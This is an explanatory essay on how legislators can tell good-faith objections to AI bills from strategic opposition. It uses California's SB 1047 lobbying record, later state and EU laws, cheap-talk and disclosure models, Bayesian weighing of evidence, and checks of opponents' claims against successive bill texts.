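# Telling good-faith objections to AI bills apart from strategic opposition

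## What separates a good-faith objection from strategic opposition?

Since 2024, California, Colorado, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on artificial intelligence (AI), and companies, investors and trade groups have fought over the text of nearly all of them. Some objectors want the legislature to fix a flaw in the bill. Others want no law at all and raise whichever complaint seems most likely to persuade. A legislator who mistakes a determined opponent for a critic of the drafting will spend months on amendments that win nobody over. Dismissing a good-faith critic may leave a flaw in the law that the critic had already pointed out.

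Many kinds of objectors opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), it would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take reasonable care against catastrophes, write and follow a safety plan, undergo a yearly outside audit and keep the ability to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

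On July 23, Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, complained to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that the bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident would distract the people dealing with the incident. It asked for 15 days. A month later, the California Chamber of Commerce told Assembly members in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill and predicted a "potentially devastating impact on the entire AI ecosystem". The chamber also objected to particular clauses, including the shutdown duty and a rule that data-center operators must collect information on their customers, but it proposed no new wording for either of these.

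### The definition and its difficulty

An objection is in good faith when the stated reason is why the objector opposes the bill, so fixing the stated problem would end or at least soften the opposition. In strategic opposition, the objector chooses reasons for their effect, so fixing the problem would not end the opposition. The distinction doesn't depend on tone or on whether the objector has money at stake. A company may object in good faith to a fault that would cost it a great deal of money.

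The difference lies in what an objector would have done if the bill had been different, and legislatures sometimes come close to showing this when they amend a bill. CalChamber's (2024) list of final positions for the year records that it dropped its opposition to AB 2013, a bill on disclosing the data behind AI systems, after amendments replaced a description of each dataset with high-level summaries. It also became neutral on SB 942, a bill on marking and detecting AI-generated content, once hidden marks were required only where feasible and reasonable. It kept its "Oppose" position on SB 1047.

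Anthropic changed its position on SB 1047. In July it had promised to support the bill if the legislature made all the changes it asked for, and warned that it might not if the legislature made only some. Wiener then amended the bill and said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). On August 21 Anthropic (2024) wrote to the governor that the new text was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed, and that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". It added that it was not certain, and listed its remaining concerns, including the short reporting deadline.

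An opponent's conduct can't prove whether its objection is in good faith. Each bill has only one history, so nobody can observe what the chamber would have done if SB 1047 had dropped every clause it objected to. Amendments also tend to arrive in bundles, so it can be hard to tell which one changed an opponent's position. An opponent that goes neutral may have concluded that the bill would pass anyway, and one that stays opposed may have a second, equally sincere objection. A company that wants a weak law will also readily propose fixes, since each fix weakens the law. Tests of good faith can therefore only give an estimate, by comparing an objector's conduct with how it would probably behave if it meant its stated reason and how it would probably behave if it didn't.

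Some objections cannot be resolved by amending the bill. OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener, arguing that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models and warning that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. It suggested no changes to the wording, and none would have met its objection. Such an objection can still be in good faith. Since a federal law would address it, the evidence of good faith is how the objector responds when federal bills appear. The chamber's alert combined this kind of objection with complaints about specific clauses. The chamber may have sincerely objected to a state regulating the technology itself, but by its own account, fixing the clauses would not have satisfied it.

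Self-serving sincerity falls between good faith and strategy. The objector believes an argument, but partly because believing it is profitable. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that by its own count held investments in nearly 100 AI developers, told Wiener that it was raising the issue of the bill's criminal penalties "in good faith", and it cited sections of the bill in support. The firm may well have believed everything it wrote. Its investments would have made the argument easy to believe, and nothing in the letter shows how much of that belief came from them and how much from the bill's text. Once an amendment grants its first point, such an objector can come to hold a second with equal conviction, which looks just like strategy to outsiders.

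### Sincerity and correctness

Whether an objector means a claim and whether the claim is true are separate questions. SB 1047 offers a plausible example of every combination.

Some opponents claimed that developers would have to prove their models safe. A group of Caltech researchers objected that such proof was "virtually impossible". As Brookings pointed out, the text at that time asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The bill put no duties on academics, so the researchers had no compliance costs of their own to avoid, and an honest misreading is the most likely explanation. CalChamber had less excuse, because its August alert discussed the "reasonable care" standard that had by then replaced the older wording. The alert argued that this standard might demand near-certainty where a third party could misuse a model. In October, CalChamber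 dropped that argument but still described a duty to "guarantee that no critical harm will ever arise".

The chamber was right about another clause. The April 2024 draft covered models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and also any model that could be expected to perform as well on commonly used benchmarks (standard tests of ability). A coalition led by the chamber objected that nobody could know what the benchmark clause meant in practice. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in its analysis of the bill, agreed that the definition lacked clarity and asked who would choose the benchmarks.

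In July, Anthropic objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to sue a developer over its safety practices before anything had gone wrong. Brookings confirms that the earlier text gave the attorney general this power and that the amended text limited such suits to cases where harm was imminent or had already happened. Brookings also considered the change a significant loss of protection, so describing a clause accurately does not settle whether it was bad. "Correct" in the table below means only that the objector's claim about the bill was true.

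| | Correct | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Anthropic: the state could sue before any harm. The company softened its position when the text changed. | Caltech researchers: developers would have to prove their models safe. The text asked for "reasonable assurance". |
| Strategic | CalChamber: the benchmark definition was unclear. Committee staff agreed, but the chamber later held that no clarification could fix the bill. | CalChamber: developers would have to guarantee that no harm would ever arise. The chamber repeated this after the standard had become "reasonable care". |

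The columns are much more certain than the rows. The chamber is in the lower row because of its own sentence about fine-tuning, but a reader who thinks it sincerely opposes any state law on AI models would move both its entries up. A reader who thinks Anthropic wanted a lighter law and presented that wish as a drafting point could move Anthropic down. Neither change would affect the columns. The benchmark clause was unclear no matter who complained about it, and a legislator who ignored the complaint because of its source would have kept a bad clause.

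### The laws in dispute

Most of the state laws that followed SB 1047 apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains that the law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, the period Anthropic had asked for in 2024. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation.

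New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. It also focuses on published safety plans, but it sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The first version required outside evaluations, and the signed version dropped them after fierce opposition, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

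Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and from January 1, 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they keep the commitments in their safety documents. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe this in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as the first such mandate in any state. A similar Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, was still at an early stage in June 2026. The draft required developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators but did not require them to hire any.

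Colorado's law instead targets automated decisions about people's jobs, loans, housing and medical care. SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, would have required developers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination from February 1, 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The start date later moved to June, and the law never took effect. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, most of which applies from January 1, 2027. The new law drops the required impact assessments and risk-management programs and relies on notices to consumers and explanations of decisions that go against them, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*.

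The EU AI Act, enacted in June 2024, is the broadest of these laws. It places duties on high-risk uses of AI and on general-purpose models, and CSIS found that it covers more models and a wider set of harms than any American state law. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

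### Who objects, and how legislatures record it

The frontier laws would place duties directly on developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, while investors own shares in companies that might have those duties. Trade groups speak for many firms, and in the first months of a bill they may be the only industry voice on the record. All nine opponents that the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed for SB 1047 in April 2024 were associations. A firm can oppose a bill through its association without writing anything under its own name. A joint letter also has to suit every member, so its complaints probably tend to be general ones that all of them share.

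Open-source researchers have a different worry, because they cannot recall a model after publishing it for anyone to download and change. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that SB 1047's shutdown duty would kill open-source AI for this reason, and Brookings judged the bill's wording at the time ambiguous enough to explain the fear. Businesses that use AI built by others matter most in Colorado, where the law covers employers, lenders and landlords.

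Objectors to the same bill can also want opposite things. The Colorado General Assembly's hearing summary for SB 24-205 shows that the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, the Colorado AFL-CIO and a representative of the Alphabet Workers Union all testified against the bill in committee, so a tally of opponents would count the employers' lobby together with the unions.

An organization's formal position on a bill ought to help distinguish good-faith objections from strategic opposition. In California, a letter labeled "oppose unless amended" means that the organization opposes the current text but will drop its opposition if the bill's author makes the changes it names. "Support if amended", the label Anthropic used in July 2024, means that the organization will support the bill if its changes are made. "Neutral" often marks a former opponent that got enough of what it wanted. The conditional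 labels are the closest thing to a written statement of what would change an organization's position, but some committees discard them. The California Senate Human Services Committee notes only letters marked plainly "Support" or "Oppose" in its analyses, and the California Senate's *Letters of Support and Opposition* gives the same rule for another committee. Under an older rule in the California Senate's *Position Letters*, "oppose unless amended" counted as opposition and "support if amended" as no position at all. Anyone who wants to know what would have satisfied an objector therefore has to find the letter. Digital Democracy's *AB 2063* describes a proposal to publish all position letters filed through the legislature's portal, starting with the 2027–28 session.

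Colorado requires professional lobbyists to disclose whether a client is supporting, opposing, amending or monitoring a bill, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *C.R.S. Title 24 Government*. During a session, they must report a new position within 72 hours, according to the Colorado General Assembly. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a bill tracker's page on SB 24-205, lists both the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the security company ADT as "amending", and Amazon as "monitoring". The ACLU and ADT presumably wanted different amendments, but the label doesn't show what either one wanted to change.

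Labels like these can start an inquiry but can't finish it. Four tests use what objectors write and do, and they apply equally to a bill's supporters:

1. Does the objection match the text of the bill?
2. Does the objector name a change that would satisfy it, and accept that change when offered?
3. Do the objector's predictions of cost or impossibility come true?
4. Does the objector take the same position on similar laws in other places?

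## How much should an objector's financial interest count against its argument?

Nearly every company that objects to an AI bill would pay something to comply with it, and most trade groups represent such companies. A legislator has to decide how to weigh this financial interest before running any of the four tests. It should count heavily against a claim that only the objector can verify, and very little against an argument that anyone can check. Financial interest alone is weak evidence of strategic opposition, because companies that object in good faith usually have money at stake too.

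### Two opposite errors

One error is to reject an argument because of who makes it. Logicians call judging a claim by its origin the genetic fallacy. The version that matters most in lobbying is the circumstantial ad hominem, which Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* describes as alleging that a self-interested motive or a dogmatic bias lies behind an opponent's position. Krabbe and Walton's *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (1993) discusses a harsher move, claiming that an opponent's situation makes it inappropriate for them to argue the point at all.

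Suppose a developer complains at a hearing that a bill's audit clause names no standard for the auditor to apply, and someone replies, "Of course a developer opposes the audit, since it would have to pay for it." The reply may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because anyone can read the clause and see whether it names a standard.

Introductory textbooks usually class all replies that point to a speaker's financial interest as fallacies, but Hitchcock disputes that. A firm's motives are relevant when it asks legislators to take its word, for example by saying that compliance would occupy two hundred engineers. If it argues from the bill's text, legislators don't need to trust it.

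The opposite error is to take an interested party's word on facts that only it can see. Developers know far more than legislators about what their safety testing costs or how long it takes to investigate an incident. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree about something the novice can't assess directly. He proposed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of the expert, the expert's interests and biases, and the expert's track record. Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for policymakers, recommends a very similar list of questions for deciding whom to believe when one can't judge the claims themselves.

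Interests are only one item on Goldman's list, and they help most when one expert has a stake and the other has none. In disputes over AI bills, both sides often have a stake. A developer would have to pay for a mandatory audit, and an auditing firm that testified in favor of it would expect to sell audits. Track records are more useful here, because people can later check some claims that a novice couldn't judge when they were made. Goldman's example is a predicted eclipse, which people can confirm by looking up on the day even if they can't follow the astronomer's calculation. Some philosophers have since objected that a novice needs expertise to apply criteria like these well. A legislator with a good committee staff is better placed than Goldman's novice, but still depends on the objecting firm for its internal figures.

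### How much a biased firm can credibly say

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a speaker knows something that a listener must act on. Suppose the speaker is a firm that knows the true cost of complying with a bill, on a scale from 0 (trivial) to 1 (ruinous). The listener is a legislator who knows only that every point on the scale is equally likely.

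After hearing the firm, the legislator chooses how much relief to grant, also from 0 to 1, perhaps as exemptions or longer deadlines. The legislator wants the relief to equal the true cost. The firm wants it to exceed the true cost by a fixed amount, b, which is the firm's bias and is known to the legislator. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the relief it wanted and the relief granted.

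Suppose b is 1/20, so that a firm with a true cost of 0.40 wants relief of 0.45. If the legislator believed exact figures, the firm would say 0.45. A legislator who expected this would subtract 0.05, and the firm would then say 0.50. Each correction would lead the firm to exaggerate more, so no exact figure is credible.

Vaguer statements can be credible. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing what it does, the speaker reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth. (*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, by Kono and Kandori (2021), corrects mistakes in the proof and confirms the result.) When the legislator hears "somewhere in this interval", the best response is to grant relief equal to the interval's midpoint.

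One condition fixes where the intervals begin and end. A firm whose cost sits exactly on a cut-off must be indifferent between the two neighboring statements, since otherwise firms just beside it would switch. Call the cut-off t, the length of the interval below it L and the length of the interval above it M. The lower statement earns relief of t − L/2 and the upper one earns t + M/2. The firm wants t + b, which must lie exactly halfway between them:

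t + b = t + (M − L)/4, so M = L + 4b.

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.2 when b is 1/20. Three intervals have lengths L, L + 0.2 and L + 0.4, which must add up to 1, so L is about 0.13 and the cut-offs are about 0.13 and 0.47. Four intervals would need a negative L, so this firm can credibly distinguish at most three levels of cost. It can say "cheap", "moderate" or "very costly", and "very costly" covers everything from 0.47 to 1, more than half the scale. So a firm facing ruin and a firm with costs near the middle of the scale send the same message and get the same relief, about 0.73.

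*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives general formulas for this case, which the table applies to several levels of bias. The last column shows how much the firm's statement reduces the legislator's average squared error, as a share of the error from guessing the midpoint of the whole scale.

| Firm's bias (b) | Most messages it can credibly send | Share of the scale covered by the highest message | Error removed |
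|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 26% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 53% | 81% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 74% | 58% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 90% | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% | 0% |

A mildly biased firm is well worth hearing, even though its highest claim is very imprecise. Once the bias reaches a quarter of the scale, the legislator learns nothing from the firm's statement. Discounting a firm's claims for bias doesn't imply that it is lying, since sincere but self-serving claims need the same correction as deliberately inflated ones.

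These are best cases, because the model always has another equilibrium in which the legislator ignores the firm and the firm says whatever it likes. Jain and Roy point out that both sides prefer the most informative equilibrium, which is a reason to expect it but doesn't guarantee it. The model also assumes that the legislator knows the firm's bias and that the two meet only once. Real legislators have to guess the bias, and lobbyists come back every session and have reputations to protect.

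According to *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), earlier laboratory versions of the game found that people convey less information as interests diverge, but often more than the theoretical maximum. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave the speaker's role to eight AI models and found that the models announced the true figure plus their bias. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true figure. Professional lobbyists have had more practice than laboratory subjects, so a legislator should not count on them to be as informative as those subjects or as predictable as the models.

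A firm's bias also varies from question to question. A developer and a legislator may have nearly the same interests when the question is how many days an incident report takes to prepare, but very different ones when it is whether the state should fine developers at all. Jain and Roy give a similar example, in which a spending agency wants a bigger budget than the treasury does, especially in good times, so an optimistic public forecast makes the agency's account of its needs less credible. By the same reasoning, a legislator may learn more by first settling that reports will be compulsory and then asking how long they take. Before that is settled, the firm has an incentive to use the deadline as an argument against having reports.

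### Claims that anyone can check

A financial interest should be weighed differently when the listener can verify what the objector reports. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modeled an interested party, such as a regulated firm facing a regulator, that can withhold data but cannot misreport them. He found that the regulator should treat the firm with "extreme skepticism", assuming that it withholds only what hurts its case. The firm's best response is then to disclose everything.

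Suppose firms' compliance costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, firms can prove their costs with documents, and each wants the legislature to think its cost is high. A firm with the highest cost will certainly disclose, so legislators can infer that a silent firm's cost is lower. If they assume silent firms average 0.5, every firm above 0.5 does better by disclosing. The firms that remain silent then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 disclose as well. This continues until legislators can infer that a silent firm's cost is near zero.

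Milgrom's result requires that communication cost nothing and that the regulator be able to detect withholding. Both conditions can fail in a fight over an AI bill, because cost documents may contain trade secrets and a firm may have no estimate for a law nobody has yet complied with. If half of all firms had no estimate and nobody could tell which half, the unraveling would stop early: firms with costs above about 0.41 would disclose, and the legislator should read silence as a cost of about 0.41. Silence deserves more suspicion when a company must already have the figure, such as its spending on the safety testing it advertises, than when it concerns a duty no one has performed.

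The letters against SB 1047 contain both checkable and uncheckable claims. When Andreessen Horowitz cited the bill's sections on criminal penalties, a staffer could compare the claim with the text. When OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California, nobody could verify the prediction, and OpenAI would lose little if it proved false. Much testimony falls between these extremes because firms can lie but may suffer for it later, a situation Kartik models in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. A legislator can make a claim easier to check by asking for the staffing plan or vendor's quote behind it, and by recording the prediction so that someone can look it up once the law applies.

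### Adding up the evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion. Here, it is the probability of the evidence if an organization's opposition is strategic, divided by its probability if the objection is in good faith. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of strategic opposition against good faith after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. All the probabilities below are illustrative.

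If, for example, 95% of strategic opponents and 85% of good-faith objectors have money at stake, the likelihood ratio is 95/85, or about 1.1. A legislator who thought an objection equally likely to be strategic or in good faith would raise the probability that it is strategic from 50% to 53% after learning that the objector has money at stake. That change is too small to justify much research into objectors' finances.

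An objector's financial interest matters more when judging whether a claim that can't be checked is true. If a firm would call a rule ruinous in 90% of the cases where it is and 60% of the cases where it isn't, its statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises a 50% probability of ruin to 60%. If an engineer with no stake would call the rule ruinous in 80% of the true cases and 10% of the false ones, the engineer's statement has a ratio of 8 and raises the probability to 89%. The firm's statement is weaker evidence, but it is still evidence that the rule would be ruinous, so a legislator would be wrong to conclude that a rule must be cheap because the industry calls it ruinous.

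A statement against the speaker's own interest can be very strong evidence. If a firm would call a rule affordable in 20% of the cases where it is affordable and only 1% of the cases where it is ruinous, then hearing the firm say so multiplies the odds that the rule is affordable rather than ruinous by 20. This assumes that the firm has no hidden reason to want the rule, such as a rival that would find it harder to comply.

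Suppose a trade group opposes a bill, and a legislator starts with even odds that the opposition is strategic. The legislator then gets three test results.

| Test result | If strategic | If in good faith | Likelihood ratio | Odds of strategy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group misdescribes a clause | 60% | 30% | 2 | 2 to 1 |
| It declines an amendment that cures the stated fault | 60% | 20% | 3 | 6 to 1 |
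| It opposes a much milder bill in another state | 60% | 20% | 3 | 18 to 1 |

Odds of 18 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 95%, which is too high if the second and third results are connected. A group that sincerely believes only Congress should regulate AI would decline the amendment and oppose the milder bill for the same reason. So among good-faith objectors that have already declined an amendment, perhaps 50% would oppose the milder bill, compared with 20% of all good-faith objectors. If the figure for strategic opponents stays at 60%, the third ratio falls from 3 to 1.2, and the final odds are 7.2 to 1, or about 88%. The chance of wrongly accusing a sincere group is then 12%, more than double the 5% from simply multiplying the ratios.

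The result also depends on the starting odds. A legislator who began by thinking strategy only a quarter as likely as good faith would end at odds of 1.8 to 1 in favor of strategy, or 64%, on the same evidence. Ideally, the starting odds would come from how past objections turned out, including the record of industry cost forecasts. Without that data, they are a judgment on which careful people may differ.

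It is easy to count connected evidence twice when reading letters. Ten associations that sign one coalition letter have supplied one argument and shown that ten associations were willing to sign it. Goldman similarly argues that an expert who would agree with a leader whatever the leader said adds no weight by agreeing. People seem to be poor at allowing for this. Mayskaya (2017) describes an experiment, run with Li Song, in which participants in a simple circle of four appeared not to account for information that might have reached them more than once. The same caution applies to open letters supporting a bill.

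### What businesses cite when they comment

If interested parties tend to rely on their own word, their citations should reflect that. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested something close to this on public comments to US federal agencies about AI. They collected 40 dockets, which are files of comments on a proposed rule or a request for information, from 10 agencies, and kept only dockets that led to some government response. They then removed duplicates, extra attachments and comments shorter than two pages, which reduced the 13,698 comments to 2,664.

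A language model extracted the citations, and the researchers checked its output against comments they had marked up by hand. They sorted commenters into six types and compared how many sources each type cited, using a statistical model that controlled for comment length and accounted for organizations that commented repeatedly.

In comments of the same length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. Trade groups and coalitions cited 1.7 times as many sources, government bodies 2.2 times, civil society organizations 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Trade groups cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms, but research articles at about the same rate. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labor in which firms speak informally and their associations argue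 from law and government documents.

The researchers expected businesses to cite their own work more than others do, but found no reliable difference between types of commenter. About half of business comments cited something the business itself had produced. Across all types, just 38 organizations made 55% of the self-citations. Of these, 13 were civil society organizations, the largest group, and 10 were businesses.

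Tran and colleagues conclude that these comments give little support to the idea that industry captures regulators by overwhelming them with technical information. They also argue that thinly sourced comments conflict with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy. This second conclusion goes further than a citation count can support. A developer describing how its own systems work may have nothing to cite, and the count doesn't distinguish firms that demanded more evidence from firms that never mentioned it. The finding does suggest that more of a typical business comment rests on the firm's word, and that part should get less weight.

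The method has other limits, several of which the researchers acknowledge. They did not examine why each source was cited, so a source cited in order to attack it counts the same as one cited in support. Websites were the largest category of source, and a website may hold a careful technical report or a press release. The study does not show whether any citation influenced a regulator. The two-page minimum removed 10,452 comments, most of them from individuals, and one regression table lists 26 dockets, while the full collection has 40. The comments also went to federal agencies, many of which had asked for information without proposing a rule, so the pattern may differ in letters to a state legislature about a particular bill.

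Tobacco regulation shows why the quality of sources matters more than their number. *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products* (Hemmerich, Klein and Berman, 2017) compared the evidence that supporters and opponents of a US proposal to regulate e-cigarettes cited in their comments about flavors. Opponents relied more on sources that had conflicts of interest and had not been peer reviewed. *'It will harm business and increase illicit trade'* (Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2014) examined 74 pieces of evidence that four tobacco companies had cited against standardized cigarette packaging in Britain. It found that the evidence was poor in quality and that the companies had cited no independent, peer-reviewed work that supported their case.

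Those four companies' submissions ran to 1,521 pages and cited 143 pieces of formal research, according to *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation*. A legislator can judge such evidence better by checking who paid for each source and whether anyone without a stake has found the same thing than by counting pages or citations.

### Undisclosed ties

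Readers can discount an argument for its author's financial interest only if the author discloses it. A 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers commit to far-reaching rules. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object that five of the article's seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had cofounded companies including World Labs and Databricks. In October 2024 the article gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving personal views, but the note did not name the companies.

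Casper and colleagues compare the episode to the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which, they write, industries cast doubt on the science and asked for more research before anyone acted. They print three unlabeled quotations and invite readers to guess the sources: a doctor testifying to Congress on tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a California AI bill. The passages sound alike, but a sincere person who thought the evidence was thin would use the same words, so the resemblance is weak evidence of strategic opposition, with a likelihood ratio not far from 1. Casper and colleagues also warn against judging this coalition from quotations out of context.

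Their more useful argument is that if regulators lack data on AI risks, the first rules should be ones that produce it, and they list fifteen goals of that kind. A legislator can then ask anyone who objects that a bill is premature whether they would support a rule requiring developers to report incidents or document their testing. An objector who says the evidence is too thin, and also opposes collecting it, has a harder time claiming good faith.

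The missing disclosures weaken some parts of the 2024 article more than others. Readers can assess its reasoning about when to regulate without knowing who employs the authors, but they have to rely more on the authors' judgment about how strong the current evidence is, so the ties are relevant there. Fei-Fei Li, who criticized SB 1047's shutdown duty, was one of the five because she cofounded World Labs. That is a reason to discount an unsupported prediction from her about the industry's future, but not her reading of the shutdown clause, which anyone can compare with the bill.

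Disclosing a speaker's bias may not always leave the listener better informed. Jain and Roy cite earlier models in which a listener learns more when the bias stays hidden, because speakers with different biases then send the same messages. Those results depend on particular assumptions about who knows what. A legislator reading signed letters about a bill can at least ask each signatory, and the bill's supporters, who pays them.

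People outside the AI industry also make arguments that suit it. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, defends "doing less". He holds that existing general law on fraud, contracts and injuries can handle most harms from AI, and that legislators can't gather enough information to write good rules for a technology that changes so fast. An AI company could endorse much of that, but it would be less comfortable with his other reason for restraint, that the largest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. On that view, a big developer's support for an AI bill needs as much scrutiny as its opposition.

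## Does the objection describe what the bill says?

The first test compares an objection with the bill's text on the day the objector spoke. Anyone can run it without inside information or guesses about motives. The date matters because a bill's text can change quickly. BillSponsor's tracking page, *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), lists twelve versions of SB 1047 between February 7 and September 3, 2024, three of them from the four weeks between June 5 and July 3. Someone who read the bill carefully in May and objected to it in late June could easily have been wrong about what it said.

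1. Find the version that was current on the day of the claim.
2. Find the clause behind the claim, and the definitions of the terms in it.
3. Write down in plain words who must do what.
4. Compare that with the claim.
5. Check whether the objector repeated the claim after someone pointed out the clause.

Checking an objection against the bill's current text can be enough to settle a dispute. A group of House Democrats objected that SB 1047 would make developers follow testing guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not yet written. The bill's supporters called this false in *Setting the Record Straight*. The June 5 text did require developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included NIST's. But the Assembly had amended the bill on June 20, before the Democrats objected, so that developers only had to consider the guidance.

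The table compares three versions of SB 1047. The first is the June 5 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the bill's formal name. The second is the June 20 text, which appears in a staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The third is the final text that the Legislature sent to the governor. A "covered model" is one large enough to fall under the bill, and fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data.

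| Clause | June 5 | June 20 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in safety | "Reasonable assurance", which is not full or practical certainty | Same | "Reasonable care" |
| Statement to the state | Certification under penalty of perjury | Same | Statement of compliance, with no perjury clause |
| Full shutdown | Copies held by the original developer or a data-center operator, with an exception for open licenses | "A covered model", and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
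| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Adds fine-tuning of a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million |

### The claim that developers must guarantee safety

In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (June 19, 2024), Anjney Midha, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, claimed that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for the harms listed in the bill. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* likewise said that developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused", and attributed this requirement to the bill's limited duty exemption.

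That exemption let a developer skip most of the bill's duties if it judged that its model had no hazardous capability, such as helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties. In the California Legislature's April 16 text, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of such a capability. "Guarantee" exaggerates that standard, but not wildly. On June 5 the standard became "reasonable assurance", which the bill defined as not requiring certainty, so Midha's description was wrong when it appeared two weeks later. The exemption was also optional, because a developer that could not give the assurance could still train its model if it adopted safeguards and no unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

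Wiener answered several of the opponents' claims on July 1 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024; a16z is Andreessen Horowitz). He described the duty as a safety evaluation before release plus basic precautions, but did not address the word "guarantee". Brookings, which found the same error in the Caltech researchers' letter, thinks such claims probably contributed to the bill's change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" in August. Courts have applied "reasonable care" for centuries, so Brookings expected the change to bring more legal certainty and less rigor.

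CalChamber found a real fault in the same exemption. A developer had to judge a model before training it, but could only test the model by training it. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this complaint, agreed that the exemption put developers in "an impossible position" and proposed deleting it. Wiener accepted the deletion at the committee's hearing, according to a CalMatters transcript. CalChamber had also wrongly concluded that the exemption would stop developers from training frontier models "altogether", when developers didn't have to use it. Deleting the exemption fixed the fault by making the bill stricter, since every developer of a covered model now had to write a safety plan and assess the model's risks.

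When Andreessen Horowitz replied to Wiener on August 2, it no longer claimed that developers had to prove anything. It quoted the definition of "reasonable assurance" and complained, accurately, that the bill explained only what the phrase did not mean.

### The claim that developers could go to jail

Y Combinator, a startup accelerator, wrote an open letter against the bill, and more than 140 technology companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. In a passage that Wiener quoted, the letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

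The clause behind Y Combinator's claim required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify each year under penalty of perjury that the company was complying. Wiener answered that perjury requires a knowingly false statement, and that "incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury". Brookings cited the same standard in California law and added that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and win convictions even more rarely. An officer who fails to anticipate a misuse has not lied, so the claim was false.

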